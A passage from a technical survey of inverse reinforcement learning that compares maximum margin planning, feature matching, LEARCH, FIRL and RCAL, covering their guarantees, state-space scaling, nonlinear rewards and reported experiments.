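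In the second experiment, a helicopter scanned an area with a laser range finder. The features included the mean and spread of elevation, reflectance and colour, along with the local shape of the ground. In areas MMP had not trained on, the planned routes often matched the teacher's. Where they differed, they were still efficient and kept to roads, avoiding buildings and grass.

The team compared MMP with two other ways of learning from the same data. One was a classifier that predicted the next move from the current cell's features and the distance and direction to the goal. It predicted between 70% and 85% of moves correctly, but its routes were poor, and its loss on new ground was much larger than either other method's. Small errors add up over a route. If errors were independent, even 85% accuracy would give only a 4% chance of 20 correct moves in a row.

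The other approach learned costs from regions that a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost. The trainer knew the planner well, refined the labels over several rounds and had already seen the cost maps that MMP produced. The resulting maps looked right, but the routes were significantly worse than MMP's. This comparison is the more informative one because the trainer had more information than MMP did and both methods used a planner. It suggests that costs can look sensible cell by cell but still have the wrong proportions for choosing between whole routes. However, the evidence comes from one scanned area, and the paper does not test feature matching, the closest competing method.

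In a much larger test, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) later compared methods on recorded trips in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the share of trips for which the planned route was identical to the traveller's, and the overlap, which is the number of road segments the two routes share divided by the number in either. The MMP figures are for a later version of its optimiser with linear costs. Maximum entropy IRL, also with linear rewards here, treats the choice of route as random, with better routes more likely.

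| Method | Cars: identical | Cars: overlap | Two-wheelers: identical | Two-wheelers: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 65.7% | 45.1% | 70.5% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| MMP | 42.4% | 65.3% | 46.9% | 70.5% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 45.2% | 69.4% | 49.1% | 72.9% |

Training started from the hand-tuned costs, but for cars MMP ended up matching slightly fewer routes exactly than those costs did, and it scored about three points lower on overlap. For two-wheelers, it matched more routes exactly. The paper describes MMP as easier to scale, because each step needs only a shortest-path search, but not robust to the noise in real trips. The result is evidence against MMP as a way to predict what people do. It is weaker evidence about transfer to new terrain, since the training and test trips were in the same cities and differed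 only in date.

Linear costs also limit the method. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) replaces them with costs that use new features learned during training.

### The comparison with feature matching

Ratliff and colleagues liken the difference between feature matching and MMP to that between generative and discriminative learning. A generative method models how the data arose and makes predictions from that model, whereas a discriminative method learns only to predict the output from the input. They say feature matching is suitable when one believes that the expert acts almost optimally in the MDP and that some policy can nearly match the expert's feature expectations, while MMP is meant only to reproduce the expert's behavior.

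The comparison is fair to MMP but overstates what feature matching assumes. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires that the reward be linear in the features and that some mixture of policies can attain the expert's feature expectations, but it doesn't require a near-optimal expert. In the two-state example, the expert with feature expectations (4, 6) is not optimal under any reward that differs between A and B, and the projection algorithm still matched it exactly.

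That expert is a harder case for MMP, because the planner returns a single best policy. If the reward differs between the two states, the planner either stays in A or goes to B and stays there. MMP works well only if the demonstrated behaviour is close to something its planner would produce, though it assumes nothing about the expert's motives.

MMP also lacks matching's guarantee that the learner will earn the expert's reward. If the learner goes to B when only A gives a reward, it earns 1 while the expert earns 4, the same result as for Syed and Schapire's learner in that situation.

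A weaker guarantee still holds for routes if the loss is the plain count of cells on the planned route that the teacher did not visit. Suppose the teacher has true costs, none of them negative, and no route visits a cell twice. The planned route can then exceed the demonstration's true cost only through the cells counted in the loss, so the excess is at most the loss times the cost of the most expensive cell. If the loss is 2 and no cell costs more than 10, the planned route costs at most 20 more than the teacher's. This holds even if the true cost depends on something the features leave out, a case Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not cover. The smoothed loss weakens the guarantee because a route one cell to the side of the demonstration has almost no loss, even if it runs through a ditch.

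*Learning to Search* makes a stronger case against feature matching. It argues that on real problems almost no optimal policy matches the demonstrated feature counts exactly, but infinitely many random mixtures of policies do, and some of these mixtures behave very differently from others. Abbeel and Ng's method uses mixtures to get around the lack of a single matching policy, but the differences in behavior are a concern for anyone who wants a robot to drive like the teacher on every run.

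MMP's clearest advantage is in how it learns from many maps. Its objective has a separate term for each map, and no term can be negative, so a good route on one map cannot cancel a bad route on another. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm could also learn from several maps, if they were treated as a single MDP that starts on a random map, and its reward weights could then be used to plan on new ones. But it would match only the average features over all the maps, so too much grass on one map could make up for too little on another.

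## Finite, large and infinite state spaces

Maximum margin planning can handle large maps because a route planner such as A* can usually find the optimal route without examining every cell. Ng and Russell's first program must treat every state individually, since it has an unknown reward for each one and requires the expert's action there. Abbeel and Ng's matching methods fall in between, because the number of demonstrations they need does not depend on the number of states, but the amount of planning does.

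### The tabular program

A grid of 128 by 128 squares with four actions, the size Abbeel and Ng used in their tests, has 16,384 states. The optimality condition gives three inequalities for each state, or 49,152 in all. The matrix (I − γP₁)⁻¹ has about 268 million entries and takes about 2.1 gigabytes to store in double precision. Multiplying by this matrix can make a single inequality involve almost every reward on the grid.

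One can avoid the inverse by treating the expert's values V as the unknowns and computing the rewards afterwards from R = V − γP₁V. Each inequality then compares the average value of the next states under two actions, so it involves only a few neighbouring squares. Solvers handle such sparse programs much more easily.

The number of states becomes the main obstacle when the state consists of continuous quantities. Dividing each quantity into 120 intervals gives 14,400 states for two quantities, about 207 million for four and about 3 trillion for six. The learner would also have to know the expert's action in each state.

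### A program for infinite state spaces

The second algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is for state spaces that may be infinite. It uses a linear reward, so the unknowns are k weights, however many states there are. The expert's value from any state s is linear in the same weights:

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + … + w_kV_k(s)

Here Vᵢ(s) is the expected discounted total of feature i when the expert starts from s. These k functions do not depend on the weights, so the learner has to estimate them only once. The gap between the expert's action and another action a in state s is

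gapₐ(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ (E[Vᵢ(s′) | expert's action] − E[Vᵢ(s′) | a])

which is again linear in w.

Two difficulties remain. An infinite state space has infinitely many inequalities, and Parr's course slides give the remedy, which is to check them only at a sample of states. The other difficulty is that the features may be too crude for any informative reward to make the expert optimal. The program therefore drops the hard constraints and penalises violations, using the function p from the trajectory algorithm, which doubles losses:

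- Maximise Σ minₐ p(gapₐ(s)), where the sum runs over the sampled states and a over the actions other than the expert's
- subject to −1 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 for every weight

This is still a linear program, because p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x.

The penalty can leave violations in place. Suppose there is one weight, w, and the gaps at two sampled states are 3w and −w. At w = 1 the first state contributes 3 and the second −2, so the program returns w = 1, although the expert's action in the second state is then worse than the alternative. A violation remains whenever the gains at other sampled states are more than twice as large. The expert therefore need not be optimal under the returned reward, even at the sampled states, whereas in the finite program it always was.

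### The mountain car

Ng and Russell tried the program on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill in as few steps as possible. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the actions are to accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. Slides on a re-implementation, *irl slides*, list the original settings. The reward was a weighted sum of 26 evenly spaced Gaussian bumps along the position axis, the penalty factor was 2, and the program used about 5,000 sampled states. Each state has two alternatives to the expert's action, so there were about 10,000 gaps and only 26 weights.

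According to the same slides, Ng and Russell built their model of the car by dividing position and velocity into 120 intervals each. So although the reward was a function on a continuous space, the model was a finite table of 14,400 states. This approach would not have been practical with six quantities instead of two.

The features also suited the task. In the usual version of the problem, the car receives −1 on every step and 0 at the goal, so the true reward depends only on position, as the bumps do. If the reward had also depended on speed, no choice of the 26 weights could have expressed it.

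### What sampling leaves unguaranteed

Checking 5,000 states proves nothing on its own about the others. Convex optimisation offers a partial answer for a slightly different program, one with a fixed objective that treats the condition at each sampled state as a hard constraint. Suppose the N states are independent random draws. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of states where the solution violates the condition is at most

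(2/N) × (k + ln(1/δ))

For 26 weights, 5,000 sampled states and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1.2%. The formula does not depend on the total number of states, so the state space may be infinite. Such guarantees are called PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, and *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) is about them. They do not carry over directly to Ng and Russell's program, because its objective depends on the sample and it allows constraint violations.

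Even a valid figure of 1.2% can be misleading, because it depends on the distribution from which the states were drawn. If the draws are uniform over position and velocity, the bad states could all lie on the one stretch of hill that every successful run must cross. An agent that plans with the learned reward might then leave the expert's route there and never reach the goal. Drawing states from the expert's own trajectories checks the states the expert visits, but gives the learner less information about what happens after a mistake.

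Ruling out violations everywhere requires knowing how fast the gaps can change between states. If a gap is 0.5 at a sampled state and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the condition holds within a distance of 0.5 of that state. The number of samples needed to cover the space with such neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities, as it does with a fine grid.

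### How many demonstrations matching needs

Matching avoids the state-by-state condition altogether. All it needs from the expert is the vector μ_E, which has k entries, and Abbeel and Ng prove how many trajectories are enough to estimate it. If the number of trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's value is at least the expert's minus ε, for every permitted reward.

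The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. With features between 0 and 1, each entry of (1 − γ)μ also lies between 0 and 1. For a single feature, the probability that the scaled estimate is off by more than τ is at most 2exp(−2τ²m). The probability that any of the k features is off by that much is at most k times as large:

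2k × exp(−2τ²m)

Abbeel and Ng choose τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Every entry of the unscaled estimate is then within ε/(2√k) of its true value. The length of a vector of k errors is at most √k times the largest error, so the whole estimate is within ε/2 of the truth. Setting the probability above equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound. The algorithm then runs until its feature expectations are within ε/2 of the estimate, which puts them within ε of the expert's.

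This argument does not depend on the number of states, so it works the same way for a grid with a thousand squares, a grid with a billion, or a continuous space.

With 64 features, γ = 0.99, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, though, the bound requires about 100,000 trajectories. An ε of 10 is a modest accuracy, since a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 100 after discounting.

Most of the 100,000 comes from measuring the error by its Euclidean length. The absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so an error in the estimate can change the expert's value by no more than the largest error in any single feature. It is therefore enough for each entry to be within ε/2 of the truth, provided that the algorithm can still get within ε/2 of the estimated vector. The factor k in front then disappears:

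m ≥ 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The same numbers give about 1,600 trajectories. The number of trajectories now grows only logarithmically with the number of features, as does the number of rounds in Syed and Schapire's game.

Abbeel and Ng's bound can still depend on the number of states through the designer's choice of features. If each of the 16,384 squares had its own feature, the bound would require about 44 million trajectories. It would also apply to only a narrow range of reward functions, because the absolute values of the rewards on all the squares could sum to at most 1.

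### The 128-by-128 grid

Abbeel and Ng tested how many trajectories the algorithm needs in practice. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 squares and gave each block one feature indicating whether the agent is inside it. Each block had a 10% chance of having a positive reward, and all squares in a block had the same reward. Actions failed 30% of the time, producing a random move. The expert followed the optimal policy for the hidden reward, with γ = 0.99 and a start square drawn uniformly from the grid.

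They compared the algorithm with three simpler ways of copying the expert:

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mimic the expert | Repeats the expert's action in squares where it has seen one, and moves at random elsewhere | Needs far more trajectories |
| Block policy, random | Chooses actions in each block as often as the expert did there | Better than mimicking at first, but never reaches the expert |
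| Block policy, majority | Always takes the expert's most common action in the block | The same |
| Feature matching | Learns weights for the 64 blocks and plans with them | Close to the expert after a few trajectories |

The number of trajectories ranged from 1 to 100,000, and the results are averages over 20 random grids. Mimicking has to learn 16,384 separate choices. The block policies learn quickly because there are only 64 blocks, but they use a single rule for all 256 squares in a block, even though the best direction depends on where the agent is within it. Feature matching also learns only 64 numbers, but a planner then uses them to work out a separate action for each square.

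A version given the list of rewarded blocks in advance needed even fewer trajectories. This fits the theory, since only about six of the 64 blocks have a reward on average, and the bound falls from about 100,000 for 64 features to about 6,600 for six.

The experiment favours feature matching in several ways. The algorithm knew the exact transition probabilities and solved every planning problem by value iteration, whereas the three other methods saw only the trajectories. Much of its advantage may therefore come from having a model of the grid. The hidden reward was also exactly linear in the features. The score was the value of the best policy on the algorithm's list, which assumes that someone can identify it. The main result still holds, because a few trajectories were enough where the bound was 100,000, but it concerns the number of demonstrations on a problem where planning was easy.

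### Where the number of states returns

Value iteration, the forward solver in that test, repeatedly sweeps over the grid and updates its estimate of every state's value. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 it takes about 460 sweeps to reduce an error of 100 to 1. A sweep evaluates four actions in each of 16,384 squares, so each call to the solver takes about 30 million evaluations and 30 rounds take about 900 million, which a computer can do quickly. With six continuous quantities cut into 120 intervals each, however, a single sweep would cover about 3 trillion states.

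Large problems therefore need an approximate solver. Abbeel and Ng say that approximate solvers cause no special difficulty for their method, and the geometry of the loop partly supports this. If, for any weights of length 1, the solver's policy is worth at most e less than the best one, the loop keeps making progress as long as its distance from the expert is greater than e. Below that distance, a new policy may bring it no closer. In a large state space, e may be unknown.

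In the driving simulation in "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning", the cars move along a continuous road, but the solver works on a discretised version of the problem. The expert's feature expectations, for 15 features, were estimated from a single trajectory of 1,200 samples, or two minutes of driving. This is far less data than the theorem requires, but motorway driving is so repetitive that two minutes contain many similar situations. For four of the five demonstrated driving styles, the learned controller's share of time in each lane was within 0.05 of the demonstration's. For the fifth, one lane differed by 0.15.

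Some methods are designed to avoid the forward problem. For example, *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* considers the reward only near the demonstrated trajectories. This suits an expert whose path is optimal only compared with small changes to it.

The loop also needs the feature expectations of each policy the solver finds. With a simulator, these are no harder to estimate than the expert's, because the learner can run the policy many times and average the results. The same Hoeffding argument applies, and the bound again does not depend on the number of states.

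### Estimating feature expectations without a simulator

*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) deals with continuous states and discrete actions when the learner has only a fixed set of expert trajectories, with no model or simulator. A hospital, for example, has records of how doctors treated patients but cannot try out a candidate policy a few thousand times.

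They start from the fact that feature expectations obey the same recursion as values. Write μ(s, a) for the expected discounted features after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. Then

μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[μ(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π takes there. Methods that learn values from recorded data can therefore learn feature expectations too, with a list of k features in place of one reward. Lee and colleagues train a neural network to do this. For each recorded step from s to s′, they compute the right-hand side with the network's current estimates and adjust the network so that its output for (s, a) moves towards the result. The recorded steps come from the expert, but a′ comes from the policy under evaluation, so the same records can serve for many policies.

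The expert's records don't cover policies that do something the expert never did. Suppose the expert in the two-state example stays in A. Every recorded step is then "in A, stay, arrive in A". For the policy of staying in A, the recursion is μ = (1, 0) + 0.9μ, whose solution is the correct vector (10, 0). For the policy of going to B, the learner has no record of where switching leads or what happens in B. A table would have a blank there, but a neural network would still return a number, and the loop would use it to choose the next reward.

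For this reason Lee and colleagues do not begin with a random policy, as most versions of the loop do. They first train a second network to predict both the expert's action and the next state. Its predicted actions serve as the starting policy, which should be close enough to the expert's for the records to cover it. Its hidden layers supply the features, so the designer doesn't have to write them. The reward step is then Abbeel and Ng's quadratic program with a margin of 1. (The printed constraint has +1 where the margin requires −1. As printed, zero weights would solve it.)

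Lee and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems: mountain car, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging up a two-link arm. They trained an expert policy in a simulator, but the method learned only from recorded episodes, without access to the simulator. With 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 episodes, it did better than two earlier batch methods, LSTD-μ and SCIRL, on every task, and it came close to the expert with about a tenth as much data. LSTD-μ estimates feature expectations with a linear model, and Lee and colleagues attribute its poor results to its sensitivity to which states the data cover. SCIRL relies on the same kind of estimate.

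All the methods used the same starting policy and features, so the comparison isolates the estimation step quite well. It is less clear how much the reward-learning loop adds to performance. The starting policy, which simply imitates the expert, did better than both earlier methods, and the full method matched or exceeded it. For someone who only wants good behaviour from a fixed set of records, imitation may have provided most of the benefit. The loop also produces a reward, which is what Lee and colleagues wanted from hospital data on how doctors give patients with sepsis drugs that raise blood pressure.

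Abbeel and Ng's bound limits the error in the expert's feature expectations. It does not cover the batch case, where the error in the learner's feature expectations may be larger. More records of the same expert do not remove the learner's error if the expert never takes the actions that the learner's policy chooses.

### Guarantees for the weights in continuous spaces

The guarantee for matching extends to continuous spaces because it concerns only performance. Guarantees about the reward are harder to obtain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) addresses them, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) bounds the error in the weights themselves. The latter covers Borel state and action spaces, which include finite sets, intervals and Euclidean space.

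Their setting differs from that of the margin methods. Tasks last a fixed number of steps T, and the policy that belongs to a reward maximises the reward plus β times its entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. The best policy under this combined objective is unique. It takes every action with some probability, and better actions with a higher one. The reward is linear in d bounded features, with weights θ. The method chooses the weights under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable score:

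minimise J*(θ) − θ·φ̂_E

Here J*(θ) is the highest score, including entropy, that a policy can achieve with weights θ, and φ̂_E is the estimate of the expert's feature totals. The gradient of J* at θ is the vector of feature totals of the best policy for θ. Unless the minimum lies at the bound on the weights, the best policy at the minimum therefore has feature totals equal to φ̂_E. Abbeel and Ng's method also matches the expert's estimated features, but with a mixture of policies instead of a single randomised one.

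The theorem also assumes that the objective is curved in every direction, which means no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Indicator features for A and B would violate this assumption, because the weights (1, 0) and (2, 1) lead to the same choices. Dropping the feature for B fixes the problem, and so does treating rewards as equivalent when they lead to the same behaviour.

Under these assumptions, and for a large enough number of trajectories n, the squared error in the weights is at most of order d*/n, where d* is an effective number of dimensions. The error is weighted by the curvature, so it counts for less in directions that hardly affect behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned distribution of trajectories and the best one that any permitted reward can produce shrinks at the same rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour contrast this with earlier analyses,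 including Syed and Schapire's, in which the excess risk falls only as 1/√n and grows with the square of the horizon. Halving the bound therefore takes twice as many trajectories, rather than the four times as many needed at the older rate.

Suppose the expert in A chooses once between staying, for a reward of θ, and switching, for a reward of 0, with β = 1. It stays with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 73% if θ is 1. The estimate of θ then has a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 demonstrations and about 0.023 after 10,000. The squared error is a hundred times smaller, which matches the new rate, but the error itself is only ten times smaller. The rate therefore should not be compared directly with Abbeel and Ng's ε, which is an unsquared difference in value.

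The learner can estimate the size of the reward only because the expert sometimes takes the worse action. If θ were 7, the expert would switch less than once in a thousand choices. A hundred demonstrations would probably contain no switch, and the estimate would then rise to whatever limit the designer had set. The theorem takes effect only at a sample size that grows as the curvature shrinks, and here the curvature is tiny.

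When transitions are deterministic and some permitted reward reproduces the expert exactly, d* equals βd. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no estimator can then improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors. The rate does not depend on the number of states, and unlike an earlier result of theirs, this one does not require the expert to visit every part of the space. If no permitted reward reproduces the expert, the guarantee still holds relative to the permitted reward that comes closest, which may still reproduce the expert poorly.

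Inverse reinforcement learning has no general statistical advantage here over copying the expert's actions directly. Direct copying reportedly attains the same d/n rate when the expert's policy has a simple d-dimensional form. Learning a reward needs fewer demonstrations when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated, as on the 128-by-128 grid.

Planning remains the obstacle, as it was for matching, because evaluating J*(θ) requires solving a planning problem over the whole continuous space. The statistical theorem assumes the learner has found the exact minimum. The objective is convex. When transitions are random, a maximum-likelihood objective would have a smaller effective dimension but would generally not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for random transitions can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable, even for simple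 problems with finitely many states.

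## Linear and nonlinear rewards

The guarantees that do not depend on the number of states rely on a linear reward, under which a policy's value is w·μ(π). Linearity also keeps the search for weights convex in Ng and Russell's linear programs, Abbeel and Ng's quadratic program and maximum margin planning (MMP), because their values and route costs are linear in w.

A linear reward function can represent any reward if every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for the others, because the weights are then a list of rewards. But with these features, the number of features k grows with the number of states, and so does the number of trajectories in Abbeel and Ng's bound. The learner also could not generalise, since a demonstration in one state would give no information about the weights for any other.

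Features allow generalisation because many states share a few weights, so the choice of features matters a lot. Researchers who modelled table tennis, for example, included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow as a feature.

### When the features cannot express the reward

Suppose the true reward is only approximately linear, so that R(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s), where the error e(s) is never larger than η in either direction. The value of a policy is then

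V(π) = w·μ(π) + E[Σ γᵗe(s_t)]

The last term lies between −η/(1 − γ) and η/(1 − γ), because the discount factors add up to 1/(1 − γ). If a learner π̃ matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε, and w is within the usual limits, the first term differs between the two by at most ε. The error terms can differ by twice their maximum size, so

V(π_E) − V(π̃) ≤ ε + 2η/(1 − γ)

Syed and Schapire's guarantee weakens by the same amount. More demonstrations and more rounds reduce ε but not η. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step earns at most 100 in total, and an error of only 0.05 per state allows a loss of 10.

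The bound is nearly tight. Suppose the two-state example has a single feature, equal to 1 in both states, and the true reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. The closest linear reward is 0.5 everywhere, so η is 0.5 and the bound is 10. Every policy matches the expert's feature expectations exactly. An expert who stays in A earns 10, but a learner that goes to B and stays there earns 1, a gap of 9. However, the errors cancel if the learner visits each state as often as the expert does, so poor features cause less damage when the learner has little room to behave differently.

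A linear reward can also fail to capture how features combine, even when each feature is relevant. Suppose there are two binary features and the reward is 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. The cases with a single feature on require w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, but then the reward with both on is 2 instead of 0. Even with a constant term, the best linear fit is 0.5 in all four cases.

Suppose an agent can divide its discounted time of 10 freely among the four combinations. The expert spends 5 with only the first feature on and 5 with only the second, so its feature expectations are (5, 5). A learner that spends 5 with both on and 5 with neither also has (5, 5). Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would stop there because the feature expectations match perfectly, although the expert earns 10 and the learner earns 0. With MMP, there would at least be a warning, because some slack would remain after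 training if the demonstrations covered all these comparisons. No linear costs can give both of the expert's combinations lower costs than both of the others.

Adding the product φ₁φ₂ as a third feature, with weights (1, 1, −2), makes the linear reward correct in all four cases. For example, when both features are on, the reward is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The expert's total for the new feature is 0 and the learner's is 5, so their feature totals no longer match.

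A designer who doesn't know which product of two features matters could include them all. With 64 features there are 2,016 pairs, so k rises to 2,080. The better bound on the number of rounds for matching grows about 32-fold, while Syed and Schapire's bound only doubles, even if every feature also appears with its sign reversed. But products of two features may not be enough, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Later extensions of the margin methods therefore build the combinations they need from the demonstrations.

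### Boosting new features into the planner

In MMP, the cost of a cell can be any function c of its features, at least in principle. The training objective compares the cost of the demonstrated route with that of its strongest competing route. Raising c slightly at some feature vector therefore raises the objective for each demonstrated cell with those features and lowers it for each such cell on the competing route. These changes make up the functional gradient, which gives the direction for adjusting the whole cost function.

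The functional gradient covers only the feature vectors on the two routes. To adjust costs elsewhere, the learner has to generalise, and *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* does this with a classifier:

1. Fit linear costs with ordinary MMP.
2. Run the loss-augmented planner. Label the cells on the demonstration −1 and those on the competitor +1.
3. Train a classifier, such as a small decision tree, to predict the labels from the existing features.
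4. Add the classifier's output as a new feature and go back to step 1.

In the example with two binary features, the demonstration would contain the cells with exactly one feature on, and the competitor would contain the other cells. A tree that tests both features separates the two groups, and its output is the missing feature.

Boosting methods add up many simple predictors, each trained on what the earlier ones got wrong. In this version, the linear step inside the loop also keeps the costs positive. Ratliff and colleagues later reported that the method was hard to implement and slow to converge.

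### LEARCH and exponentiated costs

Their replacement, in *Learning to Search*, is a family of algorithms called LEARCH. It keeps a function s(φ), the logarithm of the cost, and gives the planner exp(s(φ)), which is always positive. Each round works as follows:

1. Compute the cost exp(s(φ)) of every cell, subtract its loss and find the competitor.
2. Label the cells on the demonstration −1 and those on the competitor +1.
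3. Fit a function h to the labels with any standard regression method.
4. Replace s with s + αh, where α is the step size.

In the road example, one route crosses four road cells and a shortcut crosses two grass cells. Every cell starts with a cost of exp(0) = 1, so the road route costs 4 and the shortcut costs 0 after its loss of 2 is subtracted. The fitted function is −1 on road and +1 on grass. With α = 0.5, the costs per cell become 0.61 for road and 1.65 for grass after one round, and 0.37 and 2.72 after two. The road route now costs 1.47, less than the shortcut's 3.44 after the subtraction, so training stops. Grass now costs about seven times as much as road, without a floor on the costs.

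During training, subtracting the loss can still make costs negative, as in linear MMP, so a designer who uses A* has to limit the loss or truncate the resulting costs.

The simplest choice for h is a linear function, which gives costs of the form exp(w·φ). Features then multiply costs instead of adding to them. If trees double the cost of a cell and a steep slope triples it, a steep slope with trees costs six times as much. However, the exponential preserves order, so a linear h still cannot give both single-feature cells in the earlier example lower costs than the other two kinds. Doing that requires a nonlinear h, such as a decision tree.

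The log-linear version also removes a problem with units. A limit on the length of w favours features with large numerical ranges, because a small weight on them can change the cost a lot. The regression step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix built from the features on the two routes. This compensates for a change of units, such as recording a height in centimetres instead of metres.

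MMP's objective is convex in the costs but not in their logarithms, so LEARCH can stop at a local optimum. Ratliff and colleagues prove that a small enough step along the exact functional gradient always lowers the objective. But LEARCH follows a fitted approximation to that gradient, and they leave open how well this works in general.

One test compared log-linear LEARCH with linear MMP on a satellite image, using only blurred copies of the greyscale picture as features. The best linear costs were nearly uniform, so the planner took almost the shortest path. LEARCH converged within six rounds to costs that reproduced the teacher's behaviour in a region outside the training data. Since both methods had the same weak features, the improvement came from the form of the cost.

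The main application was Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. Engineers had previously converted aerial and satellite data into costs by hand, which took several days per site. For an area of about 60 square kilometres, divided into cells 60 centimetres wide, the average loss on validation routes was 0.551 with LEARCH and 0.675 with the engineered map. The team then drove the same courses with different maps:

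| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

The costs come from Crusher's onboard sensors, which record the ground in far more detail than the aerial data. With the learned map, the vehicle drove slightly farther but incurred 23% less cost on the first course and 15% less on the second. The comparison covers only two courses. Because it is with hand-tuned costs, it is evidence for learning costs but not for making them nonlinear. When the team varied the regression method, fully nonlinear functions often fitted the training routes better but did worse on validation routes. The best results came from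 a mostly linear function with a few regression trees added as features.

They also used LEARCH to choose footholds for a four-legged robot, with 961 candidate positions per step, and to choose grasps for a robot hand from 23 examples. Both tests used small neural networks for h. The results are harder to judge because the paper shows them as pictures.

### Building features with regression trees

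A classifier that sees only two routes may pick up accidental differences between them, particularly when there are many features and most are irrelevant. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called FIRL that takes the whole state space into account. It alternates between two steps:

1. Solve a quadratic program for a reward in every state. The constraints keep the reward consistent with the demonstrations, and the objective penalises its distance from the closest reward that the current features can express.
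2. Fit a regression tree to this reward. States that end up in the same leaf of the tree share a new binary feature.

Each leaf corresponds to a series of yes-or-no answers, so the new features are what Levine and colleagues call logical conjunctions, such as "in the right-hand lane and driving at speed 3". The first step can depart from the current features wherever the demonstrations require it, and the second looks for a compact description of the result. In the example with two binary features, a tree with four leaves expresses the reward exactly. (A tree that picks its questions one at a time may miss this if all four cases are equally common, because the average reward is 0.5 whichever answer the first question gets.)

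The method was tested in a highway simulator with many distractor features. The "lawful" expert drives fast but avoids speeding in the right-hand lane. Misprediction is the percentage of the expert's actions that the learned policy gets wrong. Distance is measured between the feature expectations of the learned policy and those of the expert.

| Method | Misprediction | Feature distance | Average speed |
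|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosted MMP, starting from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Boosted MMP | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Linear MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

The results for a second expert, who slows down only near police cars, are similar. Boosting did not improve on linear MMP, and Levine and colleagues attribute this to the number of irrelevant features. When they gave boosted MMP only the relevant speed feature at the start, its average speed matched the expert's, but it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane. The nonlinear part of the reward should prevent this mistake, which the average speed does not show.

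FIRL and linear MMP differ by only about four percentage points in misprediction, but they differ greatly in the other two columns. Abbeel and Ng's result is surprising because their algorithm is designed to reduce the distance between feature expectations. The reason may be that the comparison used a policy planned with a single reward from their loop, while the algorithm's guarantee covers the mixture of policies and not the reward weights. FIRL's developers also designed the test for the kind of reward that FIRL can represent.

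### Classification with a penalty on the reward

The methods so far need a planner or a quadratic program over all states in every round. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid both with a method called RCAL. It learns a score q(s, a) for each action and chooses the action with the highest score. The training objective is MMP's hinge applied to single decisions instead of routes:

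J(q) = average over the expert's records of [max over a of (q(s, a) + l(a)) − q(s, a_E)]

Here a_E is the expert's action, and l(a) is 0 for that action and 1 for the others. On its own, this is ordinary classification, which ignores where actions lead. RCAL adds this information by treating q as if it were the table of optimal values for some reward. That reward would be

R_q(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of q(s′, a′)]

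RCAL assumes that the true reward is zero almost everywhere, so it penalises the average size of R_q, estimated from the recorded transitions. When R_q is zero, each score is γ times the best score in the next state. If the only reward is 1, given at the goal, and γ is 0.9, then the correct action ten steps away should score 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The penalty therefore spreads information from states near the goal back to states the expert rarely visited. It can also use transitions recorded from other agents, even if they chose poorly.

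The penalty makes the objective nonconvex, and Piot and colleagues say they cannot guarantee a global minimum. Random transitions introduce another error, which makes the penalty stricter than intended. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state whose best score is 0 or one whose best score is 2. With γ = 0.9, giving the action a score of 0.9 makes its expected reward zero, but each recorded transition adds 0.9 to the sum of absolute values.

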